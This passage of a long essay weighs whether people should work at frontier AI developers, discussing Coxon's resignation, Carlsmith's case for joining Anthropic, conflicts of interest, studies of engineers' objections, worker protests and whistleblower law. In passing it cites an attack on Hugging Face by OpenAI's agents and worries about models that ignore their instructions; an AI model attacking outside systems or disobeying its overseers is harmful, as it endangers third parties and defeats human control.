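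The belief-based version would also have the odd effect of binding B, who takes the danger seriously, while leaving A free if A has never considered it. An engineer could then escape the rule by avoiding the safety team. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover people who would have believed in the danger if they had looked into it as they should have.

The argument is right that critics shouldn't judge people as though everyone shared the critics' estimates. If an engineer has studied the evidence and honestly puts the risk at 1 per cent, a critic who puts it at 50 per cent should argue with her about the risk. The accusation that she is knowingly gambling with people's lives at even odds would be false.

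The usual reply is that ignorance doesn't cancel responsibility. If you help elect a politician who turns out to be corrupt, or work for a firm that turns out to have cheated its customers, you have some responsibility for putting things right. But these examples support only a duty to repair the damage, which can fall on blameless people. To show that the campaigner or the employee deserves blame, one would also have to show that they ignored signs of wrongdoing or failed to check when they should have.

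Even if the bar depends on belief, it may still bind many people at the companies. If Marks is right about his industry, senior staff believe in the danger more than anyone else there, so they can't claim to be exempt because they think the work is safe.

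## Is it wrong to work for a company whose product may cause catastrophe?

People who work on AI despite believing it is dangerous have to decide whether to stay. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said he was leaving the industry. To Vima reports that he had done the same kind of work at OpenAI and had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety.

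### Leaving and staying for the same reasons

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he never called the safety work fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the companies slowed down together.

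Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Sceptics think AI companies talk about the danger partly to make their products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026), and on that theory frightening talk could also raise the value of the OpenAI shares he still owns. But someone who mainly wanted money would have stayed another two months for the Anthropic shares to vest.

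Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly expressed the same fear, stayed at Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

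These are weak reasons for staying. A company can try its best at something nobody should be attempting, and commercial pressure explains what a company does without justifying it. Fear of worse competitors might justify it, but that is the replaceability argument applied to a company instead of an engineer. Stanciuc sees Coxon's exit and Hubinger's reply as two answers to that argument, with Coxon finding it too weak a reason to stay and Hubinger finding it strong enough.

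Coxon explained why he found the argument weak in the rest of his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. He argued that anyone who joins the race to make it safer needs extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and he thought one might be. In his view, warning signs such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require a temporary ban on improving models.

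Forlini (2026) complained that the Anthropic worker who quit had failed to say what the public was supposed to do. This is fair, but he was mainly addressing other researchers, whom he urged to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). His post had more than 150 million views within two days, but its other effects are less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, but To Vima reports that Sanders had helped introduce such a bill the week before.

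Coxon's departure, like E's, ended his contribution but didn't undo his earlier research.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

By contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained publicly in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and values of its AI model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

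He saw a double-digit percentage chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future and said that Anthropic itself might play a part in the disaster. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that the medical and economic benefits did not currently justify building it. The only viable reason he saw for trying to build it was that someone else otherwise would. He supported a coordinated, enforceable halt until researchers understood safety far better, and Coxon could have agreed with nearly all of these views.

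Carlsmith's argument for taking the job runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic probably does more good than harm.
2. Even if it doesn't, a particular employee may do more good than harm there.
3. At least some jobs of that kind break no moral rule.
4. His own job was promising enough to be worth trying.

For the first step, he listed things that a leading developer can do and outsiders mostly can't, which were to study the most capable models and publish the results, set an example of good testing, give governments credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He thought these opportunities outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the existing one. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, because the comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and because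 he distrusted any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. The second doubt is serious because some of the most valuable things on his list, such as announcing that Anthropic's own model is too dangerous to sell, would be very expensive.

The third step relies mostly on intuition. Carlsmith thought that people he knew, including Hubinger, were right to do safety work at AI companies, so he doubted that any sound rule could forbid it. Philosophers often test rules against cases, but the method is less persuasive when the cases are one's own acquaintances and future colleagues, and a critic who believes there is such a rule will not share the intuition.

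Carlsmith also raised doubts about his own job. The worst danger may come from models that ignore their instructions, in which case writing better instructions would do little good. He also worried that Anthropic already employed so many safety researchers that adding one more would make the field even more dependent on a single company. He took the job anyway, and said he would admit it and leave if he came to think it was a mistake. He accepted that Anthropic might have to drop out of the AI race, but did not say what event would show that it should. This is a gap in his case, because people who stay to do good can easily put off leaving.

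### How much does the company's overall effect matter?

In support of the second step, Carlsmith conceded that someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it does. Her particular work can outweigh this. To see when, suppose a worker's general support, apart from her own task, increases the company's overall effect by 0.1 per cent. The figures below are invented, and positive numbers represent good effects.

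| Company's overall effect | Her general support | Her own task | Her total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| −5,000 | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| +1,000 | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Carlsmith is right that the company's overall effect does not settle whether a given person should work there, because the first worker does good inside a harmful company and the third does harm inside a good one. But a bad enough effect can settle it, as in the second row. A safety researcher who believes her company may help end the human race can't ignore the general support she gives the company just because her own project is useful.

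### Shares and free speech

One thing Carlsmith expected to affect his judgement or honesty was Anthropic's control over what he could say. He agreed to get the company's approval before publishing anything about his own work there, but he could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. If he found he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. An agreement like this protects an employee from censorship by the company, but not from the influence of wanting to stay on good terms with colleagues.

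The other was money. If J holds $2 million in shares and a long delay would lower their price by a tenth, recommending the delay costs J $200,000. Carlsmith admitted that this is a real conflict of interest but accepted the shares for the time being. He wanted money to give away, but also for security, his family and his own projects. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and he did not rule out giving them up later.

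One Anthropic employee has defended holding shares by saying he hardly thinks about their price when he argues for something that would cost the company money. Critics reasonably reply that people don't notice everything that influences them. He also thinks his colleagues' opinions and the job's prestige influence him much more, but even if he is right, the shares are still one bias among several.

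Promising the shares to charity helps less than expected, because a generous donor still wants the gift to be large. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would help more, without making safety work less attractive than capabilities work (making models more powerful). This matters most for people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. C could own many shares without affecting any such decision.

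Anthropic's own managers seem concerned about why people join. The company asks applicants about putting its mission ahead of its future share price, according to an earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), and its chief executive has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Applicants can guess which answer the company wants, so the question can't reveal much. Giving up unvested shares, as Coxon did, is far better evidence of a person's priorities.

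### Is there a rule against it?

Carlsmith's third step assumes that no rule forbids the job. Scott Alexander looks for such a rule in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). He first argues that even someone who expects good results from assassinating an elected leader shouldn't do it, because far more people think they can foresee such results than really can. If they all acted on their forecasts, the country would fall apart or become a police state. He then tries three general tests that might explain why assassination is wrong.

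Alexander's first attempt at a rule is to act only in ways that would be good if everyone did the same. By that rule Ukraine should abolish its army, since there would be no more wars if every country did so, but abolishing it alone would be disastrous. His second is not to be the first to break a norm that other people are keeping. That lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, since plenty of people online already mislead their readers. His third and best attempt forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that keeping it means cooperating while an enemy does not. Ukraine has such an enemy, but an honest blogger doesn't, because other bloggers' exaggerations aren't aimed at him and don't doom him to lose.

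Alexander sees no rule against supporting an AI company. If there was ever a norm against it, he argues, it has thoroughly broken down, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. But he notes that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard if he expected to be slightly less brutal than the average guard. He thinks that refusing that job would require acting as though everybody would follow the rule while knowing that they won't, which raises the difficulty about Ukraine again.

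That is a bad result, but Alexander gets it by using his second test instead of his third. Under the third test, a person may break a norm only if other people have broken it and keeping it would leave him at an enemy's mercy. Declining to be a guard doesn't leave the man at an enemy's mercy, so under that test he should refuse, which is the right answer. But an engineer who turns down an AI company seems to be in the same position, so Alexander's best test may also forbid some of the work that he wanted to allow.

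The engineer could reply that careful people as a group are like Ukraine, because if they all refuse to build the technology, careless people will build it without them. Carlsmith makes a similar argument on behalf of Anthropic: some of its competitors say they will race whatever anyone else does, so restraint by Anthropic would not be part of a policy that everyone follows. This reply works better for a company than for an engineer, whose refusal is like that of one recruit rather than a whole army.

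The answer also depends on how we describe the job. If everyone in the industry did safety work and nobody trained stronger models, the danger would fall, so safety work passes the test. If everyone trained models only for the most careful company, it would have no rivals and no excuse to hurry. But if everyone helped build dangerous models because others would build them anyway, the result would be much like the present race. An engineer may not know which description fits her job.

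### Do safety staff make things worse?

Some critics think safety staff do harm just by working at these companies. A respected safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and persuade legislators that it doesn't need strict rules. Critics have also complained that careers advisers concerned about AI risk recommend jobs at AI developers, including posts in IT support and product engineering, without warning applicants about the companies' records.

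They add that in other industries, engineers make a machine safe by first deciding who will use it, where, and for what. AI developers want their models to be useful to everyone for everything. If a safety researcher has no say in that goal, her role may be largely ceremonial.

Defenders reply that even a ceremonial job has some value. People inside can see what the company is doing and leave a written record of their warnings. Capabilities researchers may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. The company's internal politics may also change. Finally, employees can blow the whistle on reckless conduct that outsiders would never discover.

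Most of these benefits depend on what the researcher would do. If she would never blow the whistle, her ability to do so can't justify the job. The critics are right to ask what she is waiting for, since an unmistakable sign of catastrophe may come too late to act on. But they haven't shown that safety research never affects what these companies do. If her tests have stopped a release or changed how the company trains its models, she has a good answer to the critics.

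Critics also complain that staff don't investigate their employer. They say someone who devotes her career to a company should find out whether it is lobbying against regulation, and object if it is. This goes beyond learning what the models can do, because a company might test its own models carefully and still oppose rules that would make its rivals test theirs.

Some defenders answer that sensible people sometimes take a chance on an organisation they can't fully check, and that staff with strong but arbitrary opinions can push its leaders into mistakes. This is a reason for an employee to be careful about campaigning inside the company, but she should still check which rules it supports. If she finds that it has been supporting sensible ones, she has met the obligation and can carry on with her job.

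### Ethicists with dirty hands

Ethicists who study AI face a version of this choice even if they never train a model. Suppose an ethicist discovers that a company's product is doing serious damage. She could take a job there or accept its research money, and use the company's power to change things, or she could stay outside and keep her independence. Philosophers say someone has "dirty hands" if she must do something wrong to bring about a greater good. The ethicist would be in this position if joining the company she wants to reform also strengthened it.

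An ethicist who joins the company may also lose credibility, because people tend to trust a critic less when the company pays her. The company can point to her as proof that it welcomes criticism. And if every ethicist joined, there would be no independent critics left. On the other hand, outsiders have less access, and companies can ignore them more easily. Full independence may also be impossible when universities and research institutes take money from the same industry.

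An engineer can get some idea of her influence by imagining that she has seriously challenged her employer and predicting whether it would listen, ignore her or punish her. If she knows she wouldn't dare to challenge it, she has less influence than she thinks.

It is probably best for some critics to work inside these companies and others outside, with governments strong enough to act on what both groups discover. If so, neither "always join" nor "always refuse" is a good rule for everyone. This also weakens the objection about every ethicist joining, since nobody is proposing that they all should.

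Unlike Carlsmith's argument, the idea of dirty hands implies that joining is wrong in one respect even when it is the best choice, as Lepora and Goodin say of the aid agency that supplies a warlord. A person in that position owes the people she endangers at least an honest account of what she is helping to build. Carlsmith deserves credit for giving one, whether or not his argument succeeds.

### Should people be ashamed to build stronger models?

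Some critics want people to see work on making AI more capable as shameful. They argue that anyone who thought a company was risking every child's life would condemn the people doing it, so polite silence makes warnings about AI sound insincere. They point out that campaigners helped to end slavery and restrict landmines by making them disgraceful as well as illegal, and that officials are reluctant to enforce a law against conduct they think is innocent. They also believe that very high pay leads engineers to ignore doubts they already have. These critics think anyone who quits and tells the public what they saw should be able to regain their good standing.

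Some people at AI companies have objected to moral criticism of their work. One alignment researcher at OpenAI said comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people drawing them. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote that most of the industry's staff are either ordinary people with a vague story about doing good or principled people trying hard to do it. The Anthropic researcher thought their own work reduced the danger overall, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it was a horrible mistake.

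That last admission is honest, and it means the researcher can't plead ignorance. Whether the gamble is reasonable depends on the size of the possible gain and loss. If we treat the other 75 per cent as a chance of doing good, the gamble has a positive expected value only when the harm would be less than three times the benefit. The researcher said the harm would be immense, so the benefit would have to be immense too.

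Stigma is a poor way to influence capabilities staff in general. It works only on people who care what the critics think, who are likely to be the most conscientious employees. If they leave first, the company may become more reckless. Campaigns against dangerous technologies have usually targeted governments, companies and their leaders, so there is little evidence about what happens when people shame researchers.

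It is also unfair to condemn A and B alike for doing capabilities work. Critics can say plainly that training stronger models is wrong now without calling everyone who does it evil. Shaming people is easier to defend when it is for particular acts, such as breaking a public promise about safety or hiding a dangerous test result.

### Bad effects, wrong acts and blame

Much of this dispute comes from confusing three claims about a job: that it has bad effects, that taking it is impermissible, and that the person who takes it is blameworthy. Each can be true without the others. The table includes B and two new workers, M and N, and what was permissible for them depends on the evidence available at the time.

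| Worker | Were the effects bad? | Was it impermissible? | Is the worker to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M investigates carefully and joins a company with an excellent record, but a reckless rival later copies M's safety research and uses it to sell a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| N ignores clear evidence that a company is reckless and joins for the money, then happens to find a flaw and saves many lives | No | Yes | Yes |
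| B writes code for a rushed release because refusing would cost B's family their home | Yes | Yes | Less than usual |

The claim that Anthropic does more harm than good is about effects, while the claim that working there breaks a moral rule is about whether the work is permissible. Calling someone "evil" is a judgement about their blameworthiness or character, and it requires evidence about what they knew, wanted and could have done. Evidence that a company is harmful is therefore not enough to show that anyone who works there is evil.

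Defenders make the same mistake in reverse when they infer that an engineer's work is permissible or has good effects because she is kind, sincere and worried about the danger. Those traits are some evidence about her character, but they don't show either conclusion. If Carlsmith's argument succeeds, it still doesn't clear everyone who does similar work. A colleague who took the same job for the salary and never considered the danger might deserve blame for that, even if a careful person could have accepted the job.

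### Training models, testing them and fixing the laptops

The case for working at a developer also differs between kinds of job.

| Work | Best argument for doing it | When the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A careful company has influence only if its models are among the best | The company doesn't use its influence, or its progress makes rivals hurry |
| Safety | The work makes models less likely to cause harm | The company ignores the results, or gains more speed from the work than safety |
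| Support | The company does more good than harm | It doesn't |

Justifying capabilities work takes the longest argument, because one has to show that a stronger model will give the company influence, that the company will use that influence to reduce the danger, and that the reduction will be larger than the danger the model adds. A pretraining researcher can see whether the first is happening but may have to trust executives about the other two. Coxon no longer trusted any company to manage this while racing its competitors.

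The argument for doing safety work at such a company needs fewer steps than the argument for doing other work there, and the researcher can often check those steps herself. But a job title doesn't reliably show who does safety work. Someone on a safety team may spend most of her time making a product easier to sell, and an engineer on the training team may add the checks that reveal a dangerous flaw.

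The company's overall effect matters more for support staff than it did for Carlsmith. He could say that it didn't settle his choice, because his own task might do good even if the company did harm. An IT engineer who repairs everyone's laptops can't say this. Her own task counts as zero in the earlier table, so whether her total effect is good or bad depends on the company's. Her effect is usually small, and she may know little about the models, so she is generally less responsible than a researcher. But if she comes to believe that the company does more harm than good, she can't defend the job by pointing to the good her own work does.

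Coxon trained models, and Carlsmith was hired to help shape a model's character. They agreed about most of the danger, and both wanted a coordinated slowdown. Coxon may have been right to leave the company and Carlsmith right to join it.

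## What have AI workers done about harms, and with what result?

Unusually, millions of people read about Coxon's resignation. Most engineers with doubts about their work take them to a manager, and nobody outside the company hears what happened. Researchers have asked some of these engineers about it, but most of the studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and cover ordinary software companies more than frontier developers.

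### What engineers do with a concern

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers in the summer of 2022 whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 replies and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Seventeen people wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only one interviewee was working for a very large technology company at the time. The study relies on the engineers' own accounts, and because people chose whether to take part, it can't show how common such concerns are. It is more useful as evidence of what happened after engineers had these concerns.

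Whether raising a concern worked depended heavily on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer noticed an error in software for checking the safety of construction cranes. Several cranes had recently been in well-publicised accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. On another project, he objected to rounding off map coordinates because it would wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested flagging properties near the boundary for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. He saw no point in complaining, since he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

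Some refusals worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to do a rushed update that he believed would put patients at risk, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A machine learning researcher objected less directly to a system for identifying people in photographs, which he feared would help with surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and should make a simpler tool that checks whether two photographs show the same person. They agreed, though his objection would no longer apply once the company hired more people.

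Refusing work or resigning had mixed results. One person turned down a contract, learned that the company had hired someone else, and decided it would have been better to accept the work and do it badly. Another, who had been the only capable developer on a project, thought it had probably collapsed after he left. A third resigned and heard that the client had then cancelled the project. The second man was guessing, and the third man's client may have had other reasons. Still, these accounts fit the earlier argument about replaceability, because a resignation is more likely to matter when the person's skills are scarce or the project is already in trouble.

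Several interviewees said that what they could do depended on money. One felt able to act because he had life insurance money from his father's death. Another explained that Indian engineers on the H-1B, an American work visa tied to employment, often have to find a new job very quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. B, the reluctant engineer, is in much the same position. Interviewees also described anxiety and depression, and one was so upset about what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Only one had tried to organise a union, and he did it alone.

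### Who do developers think is responsible?

In 2020 and 2021, researchers held 63 interviews at a large multinational technology company and asked who was responsible for its AI. Staff variously named engineers, product owners, users, the chief executive, and everyone together. Some described "orphaned" systems, whose makers had left and which nobody looked after. One thought that ethics checklists made things worse because people ticked the boxes and considered themselves no longer responsible. These views come from a single company, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through their colleagues, but they show how a product can end up with nobody looking after it even though nobody refused to do so.

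David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) drew on interviews with 27 AI engineers in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Engineers build AI systems largely from modules that other people made, and pass their own modules on to others. Many interviewees therefore thought the questions in ethics guidelines were for the person before or after them in the chain. The maker of a general image recogniser may say that its risks depend on what a customer does with it, while the customer assumes that the maker has checked it. Orr and Davis (2020) had already found, in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, that practitioners see themselves as go-betweens among more powerful bodies.

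Modular work limits what each person knows, but it doesn't necessarily leave developers powerless. Tricia Griffin, a lecturer at Maastricht University, interviewed 40 developers in 2022 and asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or remove part of a live system, while someone investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said yes, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said no. Seven of the 40 knew of cases in which developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. The developers thought senior staff had more authority than junior staff, and that it was much easier to intervene before a system was in use.

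Developers can also make moral decisions without noticing when the task looks technical. One described choosing how much safety to give up for fairness while adjusting a model's metrics, a choice that may determine which customers the system treats badly.

Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie argue in *Excuses, excuses* (2025) that the industry treats developers as central to its business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. According to Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* (2025), the article discusses four excuses:

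- developers intended only the proper use of the system;
- they couldn't have known how others would use it;
- the company made them do it;
- harms such as bias or lost jobs were inevitable.

Griffin and her co-authors reply that developers who can foresee misuse should design against it, that people who select the data are well placed to anticipate problems, and that developers often have more discretion than they admit. The last reply is consistent with the accounts of the 17 who said they could stop a project. It is less convincing for the seven who couldn't, and for anyone whose manager would punish them for trying. The article relies on 12 earlier studies, so it isn't separate evidence of how developers behave.

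In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin says a developer who objects can resign, do the work badly while pretending to comply, or become a whistleblower, which often ends a career. She doesn't think current pay and conditions give developers much reason to unionise, and says "pretty much everyone has a price". Many of the people she interviewed saw the ethical side of their work but had nobody to help them think about it. She also says that developers at conferences check one another's models for technical faults but gain no prestige by asking about ethical ones.

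### From complaint to protest

When an individual complaint fails, workers sometimes act together. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) divides the handling of a harm into three stages. First, a worker or an ethics specialist identifies the harm. Management then decides whether to accept that it is a harm and what rule applies. Finally, the company responds, for example by changing the data or the product. Staff who disagree with the decision or think the response too weak may go to the press, sue, or organise a petition.

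D, who argued against the early release, reached the second stage. The executives knew about the unfinished tests and released the model anyway, so a better method of spotting dangers would not have helped. Companies often hire ethics specialists to work on the first stage, but those specialists are employees too. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in 2020 after submitting a paper that criticised the kind of language model its search business relied on. Her colleagues then protested as workers because their expertise had not been enough.

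Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied 25 collective actions about AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020, out of more than 300 in the technology industry. Ten opposed particular contracts. Workers gave three main reasons why they should have a say. Some suffered from the system themselves, like the British Uber drivers who sued over an algorithm that they said had unfairly dismissed them. Others had helped make the product. Others knew things about it that outsiders didn't, like the group of computer scientists, including 14 AT&T employees, who told President Reagan in 1986 that software for his missile defence system would be too unreliable.

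Staff at a frontier developer can most easily give the third reason, since almost nobody else can examine an unreleased model. They could also cite their own risk from a catastrophe, but because everyone shares that risk, it is a better argument for public control than for giving engineers a special vote.

It is often hard to tell whether a protest worked. In 2018 Microsoft employees asked the company not to bid for JEDI, a large military computing contract. Microsoft bid and won. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute with Amazon, so the employees got the outcome they wanted, but their protest seems to have had little to do with it. In 2020 other Microsoft employees asked the company to stop working for the Seattle police. Management ignored them but soon stopped selling facial recognition to American police forces. The employees may have contributed to that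 decision, but IBM and Amazon announced similar policies in the same week, during nationwide protests about police violence.

### Counting actions at Google and Microsoft

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, counted actions by individuals as well as groups. He searched American newspapers up to 22 March 2025 for reports about workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles he found, 154 were relevant, and these described 153 actions.

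| Most common types | Number | Most common causes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leak to the press | 33 | Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 |
| Petition or other quiet internal protest | 33 | Diversity and identity | 24 |
| Lawsuit | 25 | Palestine and opposition to war | 22 |
| | | Sexual harassment | 15 |

Workers at AI companies have protested mostly about how their employers treat them, and next most often about what particular customers do with the companies' products. The danger of advanced AI has not been a main cause of protest.

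Reported actions by workers peaked in the late 2010s and have since declined. Abdalla thinks companies' harsher treatment of protesters may be one reason, but newspapers may also have lost interest, and his method can't separate the two. He also believes protests now succeed less often, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that bar them from withdrawing under staff pressure. In April 2024, for example, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

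Protest can still coincide with change. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli military unit, after months of employee protests and a newspaper investigation into how the unit was storing intercepted phone calls. Microsoft, which had already fired several of the protesters, credited the newspaper. But the company had a reason not to encourage further protests, so its account doesn't prove that the earlier ones had no effect.

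### What became of Google's weapons pledge?

The campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, is the best-known success. In the spring of 2018, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 5,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company end its contract. About a dozen resigned. Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so roughly one in 17 signed.

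In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons. The same month, nine of the company's cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data off shared networks. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military work, but postponed it.

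The staff probably caused Google to leave Project Maven. They had asked it to leave, management gave way within months, and the company had shown no sign of wanting to stop before then. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir, so the staff may have slowed the work but did not prevent it.

Their other gains didn't last. Google later built an air-gapped cloud service and sold it to governments. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise about weapons, it removed that promise from its principles, along with one about surveillance. Two of its executives explained that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By then, competition to build AI had become much more intense, many of the letter's signers had presumably left, and nothing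 in the principles required Google to ask the rest before changing them.

Engineers who stayed at Google in 2018 because of the pledge therefore had a justification that could expire. They needed to decide again in 2025, as Rotblat did when Germany gave up on its bomb.

### A right to warn

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although he thought it would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the reports, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back shares anyone had already earned.

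In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
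- support a culture in which staff can criticise the company openly;
- not punish anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

OpenAI backed down over the shares before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that. Kokotajlo's refusal and the press reports are a better explanation. The letter may have helped persuade legislators to protect whistleblowers, which California did the following year. But an earlier California bill, which the governor later vetoed, already included such protection when the letter appeared.

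The last demand was the hardest for companies to accept, because an employee might reveal a method that helps criminals or competitors. The letter addressed this by saying that staff should not release trade secrets unnecessarily and should use a confidential channel if one existed. But without some right to speak publicly, a company that ignored every internal warning could also decide whether the public heard about those warnings.

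### Leaving in public

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, including within the company, but he gave no examples. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, wrote in *The New York Times* that she had left because the company was starting to test advertising in ChatGPT. She feared OpenAI would come under pressure to exploit the private things people tell the chatbot, and proposed other ways to fund it.

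Hitzig's objection was more useful to outsiders because it concerned a specific decision. Readers could judge her alternatives and see whether OpenAI kept its promises about advertising, though OpenAI still went ahead with the advertising test. Readers of Sharma's letter could not tell whether Anthropic had done something wrong or he was describing a difficulty that any large organisation would have. He may have had good reasons for saying little, including his duty of confidentiality, but his letter gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

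### Who does the law protect?

Whistleblower law protects people who report certain things to certain authorities, but it gives far less help to someone who simply refuses to do dangerous work.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can investigate |
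| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators or Congress |

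SB 53 covers D, whose work is to reduce risks, but probably not B or C. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports and to give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it happens in certain ways. An attack that criminals directed themselves, like the one on the hospitals, might not qualify. D would be more clearly protected when reporting that the company had lied about its tests, because SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would also cover B and C if they reported a breach of the law.

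The European rules protect more kinds of people, and they let someone go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But they protect only reports of breaches, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco may also find it hard to use European law to get a job back. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025, which could matter more to that engineer than a right to sue.

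The federal bill, sponsored by senators from both parties, would fill some of these gaps. It would cover dangers that break no law, and it would stop employers from making staff give up these rights in a contract or take their complaints to private arbitration. B could then report the unfinished tests without having to prove that B's job was about safety.

Confidentiality agreements still restrict AI workers. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered staff from going to the authorities, but it doesn't free those staff to speak to journalists. Whistleblower law also doesn't usually compensate people for what they lose by resigning. If a company fires an employee for making a protected report, the employee can sue, but an employee who resigns because the work is reckless loses their unvested shares, as Coxon did.

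Refusing a task is also risky. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, but B's code was legal. American labour law generally protects employees who protest together about their own pay and conditions, but it is less clear how far it covers protests about a product's possible harm to strangers. Staff therefore have the least protection when their work is lawful but seriously endangers other people.

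### Refusing alone and together

Abdalla also asked current and former Google and Microsoft activists to compare the risk and impact of 37 kinds of action. Only five people completed all the comparisons, and all had taken part in protests, so their answers show what experienced activists believe rather than what works. Abdalla himself favours more disruptive tactics. The activists thought that riskier actions generally had more impact. They considered resigning in protest much more effective than leaving quietly and only slightly riskier, and they ranked strikes among the most powerful and dangerous forms of protest. They rated organising highly over the long term but lower for influencing urgent decisions.

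They also thought that building a competing product combined high impact with fairly low risk. This is doubtful for AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company that they hoped would be safer, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals. If competition makes developers cut testing short, starting another company may add to the problem that the founders wanted to escape.

Refusing has much worse consequences for some workers than for others. The engineer with his father's insurance money could afford to quit, whereas someone on an H-1B visa who quit might have had to leave the country. Most staff at frontier developers are probably better off than the people in Widder and colleagues' survey, and many could find other work within weeks. But they may also have more money in unvested shares, so even a very well-paid engineer in no danger of poverty can feel trapped.

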